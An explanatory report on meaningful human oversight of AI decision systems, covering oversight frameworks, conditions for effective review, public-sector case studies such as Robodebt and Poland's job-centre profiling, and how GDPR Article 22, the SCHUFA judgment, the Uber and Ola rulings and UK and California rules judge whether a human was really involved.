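# Meaningful human oversight of AI systems and the case for uniform governance frameworks

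## What human oversight and uniform governance mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the harm it may do. Uniform governance means making the rules for AI systems, including those on oversight, the same or similar across countries or states. Many laws now rely on a human overseer as a safeguard, and many people who propose such laws want them to apply across borders.

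In a routine hospital case, a patient has a CT scan of the head after a fall. An AI tool marks regions of the images that look like bleeding, gives a probability, and moves the scan up the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist reads the images and signs a report that other doctors act on.

AI tools that detect brain bleeds catch most of them but still make regular mistakes. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya et al., 2025) followed three such tools through more than 15 months of routine practice. One tool processed 1,071 scans, of which 283 showed bleeding. It caught 264 of those, missed 19, and raised 60 false alarms, so nearly one alarm in five was wrong. Radiologists also miss bleeds, and one radiologist's report on a patient who had fallen left out a bleed that an AI tool had marked. Checking the tools' findings also takes time. The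 *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes an evaluation in which the median reading time rose by 1 minute 14 seconds when the tool had flagged a scan wrongly.

Several people could oversee the tool. The table below condenses a worked example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that twenty researchers developed after a 2025 seminar in Germany.

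| Who | When | What they look at | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radiologist reading the scan | During the reading | The AI's marks and scores, the images, the patient's history | Ignore or override the AI, look again, get a second opinion, alert the surgeons |
| Senior radiologists, safety staff, system designers | Weekly or monthly, and after an incident or a software update | Error rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports | Retrain the tool, change the workflow, restrict or suspend use |
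| Compliance officers and regulators | At scheduled audits and after serious incidents | Audit findings, reports of harm to patients | Order retraining, restrict use, impose sanctions, withdraw certification |

Only the radiologist can correct a patient's report before anyone acts on it. But a radiologist who sees one scan at a time may never notice that the AI tool does worse on images from a particular scanner, a pattern that shows up in the monthly figures.

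### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on oversight usually describe the human overseer as either *in the loop*, meaning that no decision takes effect until a person acts, or *on the loop*, meaning that the system acts by default while a person watches and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

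Some systems carry out a suggestion only after a person approves it, and others carry it out unless a person vetoes it within a set time. The two can look almost identical on a screen, but they differ in what happens if the person does nothing. The action goes ahead only in the system that allows a veto.

The same person can be in the loop for one decision and on the loop for another. In the hospital, the radiologist is in the loop for reports because no report goes out until the radiologist signs it. The same radiologist is on the loop for the worklist because the AI tool reorders it without prior approval, but the radiologist can change the order back. The label "human in the loop" therefore fits only a particular decision, not a whole hospital or even a whole product.

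Baum and Laux argue that being in the loop can amount to no oversight at all, even though a person handles every case. Someone can meet a sign-off requirement without reading what they sign. Suppose an AI tool drafts reports and a radiologist with a long queue signs every draft unread. Each patient gets the same report the tool would have issued alone, only slightly later. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses the same problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) under the name "quasi-automation". Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to treat the system as if it were deciding by itself. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough, makes this situation common.

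A safety officer can oversee the tool without approving any scans. The officer monitors the tool's error rates, knows what rates are normal, and has the power to switch the tool off. When missed bleeds increase after a software update, the officer suspends the tool that afternoon. This officer fits the definition proposed by Baum and Laux, in which an overseer has been prepared for the job and is in a position to monitor the process and intervene to reduce the risk substantially. Weeks in which the officer changes nothing can still count as oversight, because the officer would have responded to a bad run of results.

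Baum and Laux define oversight as an on-the-loop role, which is partly a choice of vocabulary. A radiologist who studies every image before signing is surely protecting patients, and most people would readily call that oversight. Baum and Laux could say that the radiologist has two roles, working in the process and checking it. They accept that one person may have to fill both, but warn that people who run a process have less distance from it. They propose adding an independent reviewer higher up, or designing the software to flag when the operator's judgment differs from an outside benchmark.

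Moving people from in the loop to on the loop does not solve the problem either. Baum and Laux, citing Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation, point out that someone who only watches must stay alert without the engagement that comes from doing the work. A person's position relative to the loop therefore shows what they could do to a decision, but not whether they are able and willing to do it.

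### The task layer and the oversight layer

Gaube and colleagues offer a fuller description that separates the work itself from the work of supervising it. The *task layer* contains the job (finding bleeds), the AI tool, the people who use it, and the organisation around them, such as the hospital's protocols and computer systems. The *oversight layer* contains the job of reducing risk, the people assigned to it, any software that helps them, and their own organisation, meaning how much time they have, who reports to whom, and who may stop what.

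They then divide the oversight layer by what the overseer is trying to fix:

- *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs before they do harm. The radiologist who corrects a report is doing this.
- *Systemic oversight* deals with patterns across many cases, and the remedy is a change to the tool, the training or the workflow that prevents future harm.
- *Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual duties, for instance when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining.

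The steps are the same in each case. Overseers monitor the task, assess the risk against their goals, decide whether to intervene, act on that decision, and then monitor the effects. They can also pass along problems they cannot fix themselves. For example, a radiologist who overrides the tool for the fifth time in a week can report the pattern to someone able to retrain it.

The layers describe roles, so the radiologist belongs to the task layer while reading the scan and to the oversight layer while checking the tool. Writing the roles down can expose gaps. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other. They also tried the template on air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and the head-scan case. These exercises suggest that the template helps people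 think through an oversight arrangement, but they don't measure whether it reduces harm.

### Meaningful and effective oversight

The EDPS defines "meaningful" and "effective" oversight separately, although writers on AI policy often use the terms interchangeably. Oversight is meaningful when it is "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions" and more than a formality or symbolic gesture. It is effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", above all by preventing or reducing harm.

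These definitions overlap, since better decisions are a kind of outcome. They can be separated more sharply by calling oversight meaningful when a person has the information, time and authority to change the outcome and uses them, and effective when it measurably reduces the number or severity of harms. This definition of effectiveness is close to how Gaube and colleagues assess it.

The EDPS describes two cases in which human oversight was not meaningful. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the algorithm, but they lacked the means to oversee it. They had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared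 tax data with the income that welfare recipients had declared, and the agency sent out debt notices where the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and could in theory stop them, but management set volume targets that rewarded them for not doing so, and many processed the notices without proper review.

Oversight can also be meaningful but ineffective. A radiologist with ample time and full authority may examine a scan carefully and still miss the same faint bleed that the tool missed. Reviewing the radiologist's working conditions would not reveal this problem, so someone has to count the missed bleeds.

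The standard for effective oversight also varies. Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of increasing difficulty. At the first, the overseer takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. At the second, the overseer spots wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. At the third, the overseer relies on the system when it is right and corrects it when it is wrong, up to the point where the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

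### Provider, deployer and high-risk system

Responsibility for oversight usually falls on two organisations, which the European Union's 2024 AI Act calls the *provider* and the *deployer*. Article 3 defines the provider as the company or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. In the example, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that built a tool for its own wards would be both provider and deployer.

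The split matters because neither organisation controls everything an overseer needs. The provider decides whether the screen shows a confidence score and includes an override button. The deployer decides who sits in front of the screen, what training they get, and how many scans they must read in an hour.

The Act reserves its strictest duties, short of a ban, for *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams, or rates loan applicants' credit. A system can also be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this applies if the system is a product that certain EU safety laws cover, or a safety component of one, and those laws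 require an outside body to assess the product. These laws cover medical devices, so a head-scan tool is high-risk if medical-device law requires an outside assessment of it.

According to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the manufacturers' industry body wanted the AI requirements for medical technology to apply only through medical-device law, but EU lawmakers decided in May 2026 to keep such devices under the Act's high-risk requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, gives a timeline in which those requirements will start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

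### Degrees of uniformity

"Uniform rules" can mean several different things. Suppose the company that makes the head-scan tool wants to sell it in two countries whose governments both care how radiologists supervise it.

Under *identical rules*, both countries apply the same text, as EU countries do with the AI Act. They can still interpret and enforce it differently. The preamble to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, gives "uniform application" as an aim and warns against inconsistent interpretations and divergent enforcement.

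Under *common minimum rules*, both countries might require a trained radiologist who can override the tool, and either could add requirements, such as a second reader. *Harmonisation* means making rules the same or alike in their main requirements, so it covers both of these arrangements.

Under *mutual recognition*, the countries keep different rules, but each admits any tool the other has approved without doing its own check. *Interoperability* requires less trust. Each country keeps its own approval process but accepts evidence from the other's, so the company can run one set of tests and submit the results to both countries.

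*Shared principles* are the loosest form. Both governments endorse a statement that people should be able to oversee medical AI, and each then writes whatever law it chooses. The company may have to meet two unrelated sets of duties.

Identical rules, minimum rules and shared principles differ in how much governments' rules have in common. Mutual recognition and interoperability concern what one authority will accept from another, and governments can adopt them however much or little their rules have in common. Similar reasoning can apply even within one legal system. The 2026 amendment allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where EU product law already gives equivalent protection.

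### Where the two questions meet

Many laws now require human oversight, but they word the duty differently, and the wording can change what an organisation must do. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. Baum and Laux argue that a person who approves everything could satisfy the wording of Article 22, while the AI Act calls for someone who is prepared and able to step in. Governments that want one rule on oversight would therefore have to choose which of these duties to make common. If they chose the weaker one, more organisations could comply by having a person approve every decision.

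## What an overseer needs in order to change an outcome

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derives from this four conditions that an overseer must meet to avert a harm: causal power (having an action available that would avert it), epistemic access (knowing that the harm is coming and which action would avert it), self-control (being capable of carrying out that action) and fitting intentions (wanting to do so).

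Sterz and colleagues call an overseer effective if they meet all four conditions, and they treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. But meeting the conditions does not guarantee fewer harms, so the conditions are better read as an account of meaningful oversight than of effective oversight.

### Causal power

Causal power is the overseer's ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. How much an overseer needs depends on the job. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking a university admissions tool may only need to be able to disregard its ranking and report problems to the provider.

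Stop buttons, manual modes and ways to undo a decision give overseers causal power over an outcome only if the deployer also authorizes overseers to use them. Sterz and colleagues use "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that nobody takes into account. They distinguish these from real but unattractive options. A worker who can halt a production line has causal power even if halting it is expensive. Time pressure can also remove causal power, since few people can use an override available for only a split second.

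### Epistemic access

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the system and the case to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. The overseer can know enough and still be unsure about a good deal. This knowledge comes from the interface, expertise in the field, and training, especially training in which people see the system fail.

Overseers need to see a system's input as well as its output. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 of the AI Act mentions interpreting a system's output but never mentions its input. A caseworker who sees the label "high risk", but not the outdated income figure behind it, is unlikely to spot the error. Poor training has a similar effect. Courts and police in the Basque Country have used a scoring tool called EPV-R to judge the risk of severe violence by a partner. The EDPS cites reports that judges and officers often lacked the training to interpret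 the scores.

Someone who sees a high risk score first tends to notice the evidence that fits it. Systems can withhold their answer until overseers have formed their own view. This seems to reduce the effect somewhat, although people like such systems less.

### Self-control

Self-control means the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion, intoxication or a dull job can remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles when so little happens that a normal person inevitably loses concentration.

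In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. According to the EDPS, US accident investigators found that the distraction kept the driver from acting in time and that Uber had not done enough to make sure the driver was watching the road.

Employers can support self-control with reasonable hours, enough staff and varied work. They can also test attention on the job. Some airport security X-ray machines add images of weapons to real scans at unpredictable moments, then show screeners whether they spotted them.

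### Fitting intentions

An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce risk while giving proper weight to other interests. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees an admissions tool. This person has power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to do harm by overriding the tool whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

Conflicting duties are probably a more common problem than malice. A hiring manager who must both invite the strongest candidates and correct unfairness in the software may find that these duties conflict. The EDPS describes experiments in which 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Robodebt's volume targets had a similar influence on the staff who were meant to check debt notices.

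Making overseers answer for their decisions may encourage them to check outputs carefully. But if they have to write a report only when they override an output, an overseer who doubts they could defend an override may let a bad output stand.

### Tracking and tracing

These four conditions apply to the person at the controls. A separate debate, about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, concerns when a whole system of people and machines is under human control. Campaigners and many governments demanded "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, drew on philosophical work about moral responsibility to propose two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

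*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if either were different. A record of correct answers is therefore not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

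*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it is capable of and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Tracing then fails because no one person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

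Tracing extends the inquiry to earlier decisions. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. But a pilot may check an aircraft properly and still find that the system prevents the right manoeuvre. Responsibility may then lie with the designers or inspectors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make this check possible.

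A review of the overseer's working conditions would miss a failure of tracking. A benefits officer could meet all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions and still spend every day correcting software that responds to the wrong facts about people's lives. Someone then has to redesign the software or restrict it to cases it can handle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest, for example, that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under human control if it drives only in lanes that cyclists cannot enter.

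Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account does not settle whose reasons should count. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, because the weapon does what the commander wants. They accept this, and say that human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. Likewise, a benefits agency would have to decide how much its software should respond to claimants' needs and how much to the budget before anyone could judge whether the software tracks the right reasons.

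### Three public systems

Poland's job-centre algorithm used 24 pieces of information about each person to assign them one of three profiles. Changing the result was technically easy, because staff could pick a different profile before approving it, but they almost never did. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the government's decision to scrap the system, puts the early override rate at just under 1 in 100. Tarkowski's *Poland*, a wider survey of automated decisions in the country, cites official data that also put it below 1%. AlgorithmWatch attributes the low rate mostly to lack of time, but also to staff's fear of repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

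In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. These responses are hard to reconcile with the idea that the override rate was low simply because the software was usually right.

The override rate may still understate how much influence staff had. Caseworkers recorded interview answers by choosing from preset lists, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work, so their choices could affect the score before it appeared. In many offices staff in effect left the decision to the computer, while in others they treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment. *How context matters* (2025) finds that policy, organisation, professional factors and technology all shaped these caseworkers' oversight, whereas earlier research on why people defer to software had concentrated on the limits of human thinking.

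About 30% of unemployed people were placed in the third profile, which in practice brought them little help, and *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that they could not appeal. Poland's state audit office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. In 2018, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system because parliament, not the government, should have set out in law which data it could use. The ruling did not depend on whether staff had been able to oversee the algorithm. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

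Spain has used VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, since 2007. According to the EDPS, external auditors found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Officers departed from VioGén at least five times as often as Polish staff changed a profile, but this does not show that their oversight was better, because the departures could have corrected errors or made sound assessments worse. To find out, auditors would have to compare the officers' decisions with what later happened to the victims. They would also need to know whether officers had time to reach their own view.

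The regulator Ofqual set up an external advisory group for the UK's exam-grading algorithm, but the group lacked causal power because it could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Ofqual used the algorithm in 2020 to standardise pupils' grades based on their schools' past results, after the pandemic led the government to cancel exams. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the EDPS notes that the algorithm disproportionately harmed disadvantaged students. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but was met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

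The government withdrew the algorithm's A-level grades within days, after a public outcry. Expert advisers can improve a system if the people in charge listen to them. But nobody in the advisory group could stop a wrong grade from reaching a student, so the group could not serve as an overseer.

### The moral crumple zone

When oversight of this kind fails, the overseer is often the easiest person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a human operator who had little control over a failure takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

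The risk is high when a machine does most of the work and hands over to a person in an emergency. The EDPS quotes Elish, who says that jumping in at the last minute "is something humans do not do well". The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, had relied on automated systems they did not understand well enough, and they were poorly equipped to fly by hand when those systems failed. The EDPS warns that the phrase "pilot error" can hide inadequate training, badly designed controls and pressure from the organisation. Gaube and colleagues write that making people responsible for an AI system without giving them the ability to prevent harm creates an illusion of human control.

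Sterz and colleagues' account can be used to test whether blaming an overseer is fair. They argue that people are morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An overseer who lacked one of these is not responsible for the outcome, unless they caused the lack themselves. The test does not require fitting intentions, so an overseer who could have prevented a harm but did not care is still responsible for it.

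In the Uber crash, the safety driver had the means to stop the car but chose to watch a television show, so the driver plausibly bears some responsibility. Uber had also given the driver a monotonous task with too few safeguards against distraction. Sterz and colleagues allow for several parties to be responsible for the same risk, and blaming the driver alone would leave out what Uber could have changed.

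Organisations could allocate responsibility according to control, so that overseers are not blamed for failures they could not prevent. Before a system goes into use, the provider and the deployer would list the ways it could fail and record who can detect each failure, who can stop it, and how long they have to act. The provider would be responsible for a hidden input or an override that does not work. The deployer would be responsible for caseloads, staffing and targets, and for any failure that no reviewer could be expected to catch. The overseer would be responsible for carelessness or bad faith within the conditions they were given. After an accident, as the EDPS recommends, investigators would ask why the operator faced so many alerts or such poor procedures, as well as why the operator did not act.

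Allocating review time on paper could become a way of shifting blame. A deployer might ask reviewers to sign a statement that they had enough time, knowing that few would dare to refuse. Overseers therefore also need a safe way to say that they cannot do the job under their working conditions.

### A job design for a benefits reviewer

Suppose a benefits agency uses software that compares claims with tax records and recommends whether to continue, cut or stop each payment. The agency cannot cut or stop a payment until a reviewer approves the change. The numbers here are illustrative, and a real agency would have to time its own cases.

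Each reviewer works a seven-hour day, with five hours for cases, one for contacting claimants, and one for training and discussion with colleagues. A simple mismatch gets 12 minutes, and a case with conflicting records or signs of hardship gets 40. Fifteen simple cases and three hard ones fill the five hours, so each reviewer handles 18 cases a day, at an average of just under 17 minutes per case.

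If the software recommends 900 cuts or stops a day, the agency needs 50 reviewers. With only 20, each case would get less than seven minutes. The agency would then have to hire more people or let the software make fewer recommendations.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. In the benefits agency, reviewers check only a sample of the recommendations to continue a payment, but they check every recommendation that would cost a claimant money. If they checked only a sample of these, they would find some errors after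 the claimant had lost income and never find others.

| Part of the job | What the agency provides | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The claim, the records used, and their sources and dates come first. The reviewer notes a provisional view, and the screen then shows the recommendation, its main reasons and the software's known weak points. | The reviewer looks only for evidence that supports the recommendation. |
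| Power to override | The reviewer can approve, change or reject a cut, or keep the payment going while the claimant sends documents. No supervisor has to agree. A named official can halt all cuts the same day if reviewers report a pattern of errors. | The override exists on the screen, but staff cannot use it in practice. |
| Protection from penalty | Managers do not use override rates or the number of cases closed in decisions on pay or promotion. Approvals and overrides both require a short reason. A reviewer can report that a queue is too long to check, and payments continue until someone has checked it. | Approving a bad recommendation becomes the safest choice for the reviewer. |
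| Feedback on results | The reviewer learns which decisions claimants overturned on appeal, and which ones a second reviewer, working without seeing the first decision, would have made differently. | The reviewer repeats the same mistakes without knowing it. |

Protection from penalty does not cover deliberate abuse, or signing cases unread when the reviewer had enough time to read them. The agency also does not give reviewers savings targets, so that they don't have to choose between meeting a target and treating a claimant fairly.

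A reviewer who handles 18 cases a day handles 90 in a five-day week. Three of these are test cases to which the agency already knows the answer. The software's recommendation is wrong in some test cases and right in others, so the results show which reviewers accept too many recommendations and which reject too many. Reviewers see the correct answer as soon as they have decided a test case.

The agency runs the same kind of test before launch, and does not use the software if reviewers approve most of the wrongful cuts. This follows an argument that Sterz and colleagues draw from *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), that there should be evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone requires them to do it.

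## How the law decides whether a human was really involved

The benefits agency in the last example needed 50 reviewers to check 900 recommended cuts a day. It could instead hire one, who would have 20 seconds per case, and still tell claimants that a person approves every cut.

Several privacy laws give people extra rights only when a decision is *solely automated*, meaning that no human had a meaningful part in it. One of those rights is usually to have a person look at the case again. If courts read these laws literally, an organization could therefore avoid giving the claimant a real review by adding a token reviewer before the decision is made.

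Weak review seems to be common in hiring. In March 2026, the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reported on its work with more than 30 employers. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the ICO found that employers often relied solely on automated recruitment tools, without effective human oversight. A draft ICO impact assessment (2026) also cites evidence that organisations involve people in decisions inconsistently.

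### Article 22 step by step

A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, finds three conditions in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). There must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit, for example, has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of decisions Article 22 covers: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention.

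An organisation may make such a decision only under one of three exceptions, which GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights and interests.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, also require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law, as well as suitable safeguards.

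Most of the difficulty lies in the word "solely" in Article 22. The Irish Data Protection Commission's public guide, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes processing as automated where it happens "without human intervention". Baum and Laux object to the wording because, read literally, it would let an organisation avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve".

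The EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading in joint guidelines finalised in 2018. They wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If staff routinely apply a computer's profile of a person without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, so how judges have answered the same question also matters.

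### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ, the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because lenders decided whether to lend.

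The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. The CJEU relied on the German court's finding about how banks behaved. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the key phrase, that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

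The CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duties to the applicant under Article 22, and the bank would be unable to explain a score it had not calculated. The court also settled an older dispute about whether people must invoke Article 22 before it protects them. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody objects.

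A token reviewer is much less useful under this approach, because the test is how closely the outcome follows the score. But the CJEU did not say what counts as "strongly", and it did not examine how carefully the bank's staff worked. Suppose a loan officer studies every file for half an hour and still refuses everyone with a low score. The judgment gives no way to tell whether the officer was persuaded by the files or followed the score.

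The CJEU left open whether SCHUFA had broken the law. It sent the case back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether an exemption in German law permitted the scoring.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the reviewers themselves. Drivers from the UK and Portugal had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, with support from the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. They sued in Amsterdam because the companies' Dutch subsidiaries controlled the drivers' data.

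One of the Uber cases concerned drivers who had lost their accounts, and so their income from the app, after Uber accused them of fraud. Uber's software had flagged suspicious patterns. Uber said a risk team in Kraków then investigated, and that two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021 and ruled that the decisions were not solely automated.

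The appeal court disagreed. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and it had closed the drivers' accounts without hearing their side, so the judges concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

When two people must agree on a decision, the second adds little protection if both see the same fraud alert and neither asks the driver about it. The court also held the thin evidence of human review against Uber. Drivers cannot find out what happened in an office in Kraków, so if they had to prove that the review was not meaningful, courts would almost always find for the company.

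The other rulings dealt with software that manages drivers' daily work. The court applied Article 22 to the way Uber matched drivers with passengers and set fares. It also applied the article to deductions from drivers' pay and to Ola's fraud scores and earnings profiles, which influenced who received rides. Each decision may involve only a few euros, but together they determine what a driver earns. The drivers won a right to information about how the software made these decisions.

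A national appeal court made these rulings on particular evidence, so courts elsewhere do not have to follow them. A company with good records of trained staff questioning drivers and sometimes clearing them could get a different result. But companies now face considerable financial risk. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber.

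### The UK and California tests

Article 22 never defines human involvement. The UK and California have both written newer rules that do more to spell it out.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. Under Article 22A of the amended UK text, still titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person.

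The UK Act does not define "meaningful", so organisations depend on the regulator, the ICO, for detail. The ICO published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, for consultation in March 2026. According to an article from the legal publisher Chambers, the ICO's position means that human involvement in employers' decisions must be active and genuine. The person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. The law firm Wiggin adds that the ICO proposes a broad meaning for "decision", which would make it harder to present a rejection as a mere recommendation.

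California's privacy agency finished its rules in September 2025. Businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which happens when a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". Human involvement counts only if the reviewer meets three requirements, which the table compares with the UK test.

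| Question | UK | California |
|---|---|---|
| What must the reviewer know? | The Act does not specify. | How to interpret the output and use it to make the decision |
| What must the reviewer do? | Take a meaningful part in the decision. The ICO expects this to be active and genuine. | Review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision |
| What power must the reviewer have? | The Act does not specify. The ICO expects authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. | Authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis |
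| Does profiling matter? | Yes. The more the decision relies on it, the weaker the case for human involvement. | Profiling can bring a tool within the rules, but it is not a factor in judging the reviewer. |
| Who can change the test? | A government minister, by regulations that Parliament must approve | The privacy agency, by amending its rules |

California's version is easier to apply. A business can train its reviewers, give them the full file and write down their authority. But the rules set no minimum review time, so a business could do all of this on paper and still leave reviewers no time to use any of it. Those reviewers could hardly "analyse" a file, but it would take an investigation to discover that they lacked the time.

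The UK's open wording can cover evasions that nobody foresaw, but it leaves honest employers unsure whether they comply. Article 22D lets the minister remove some of that doubt by declaring that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful involvement. The same power could weaken the test if the minister approved an arrangement in which reviewers do very little.

The two laws also attach different consequences to failing the test. In the UK, an organisation may generally make solely automated decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, quotes the ICO describing this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data.

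California requires businesses to notify people before using the technology and, if people ask, to explain how it was used on them. People also have a right to opt out, with several exceptions. For instance, a business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. As of early December 2026, the amendment is still a proposal.

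The Commission wanted Article 22 to state that organisations *may* make solely automated decisions, but only under the three existing exceptions. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. Both wordings allow the same decisions on paper, but they could lead to different results in court because judges tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

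A second change in the Commission's text, with more practical effect, would let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, an employer or lender that relies on contractual necessity has to explain why a less intrusive method, most obviously a human decision, would not work. EDRi warned that automation could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

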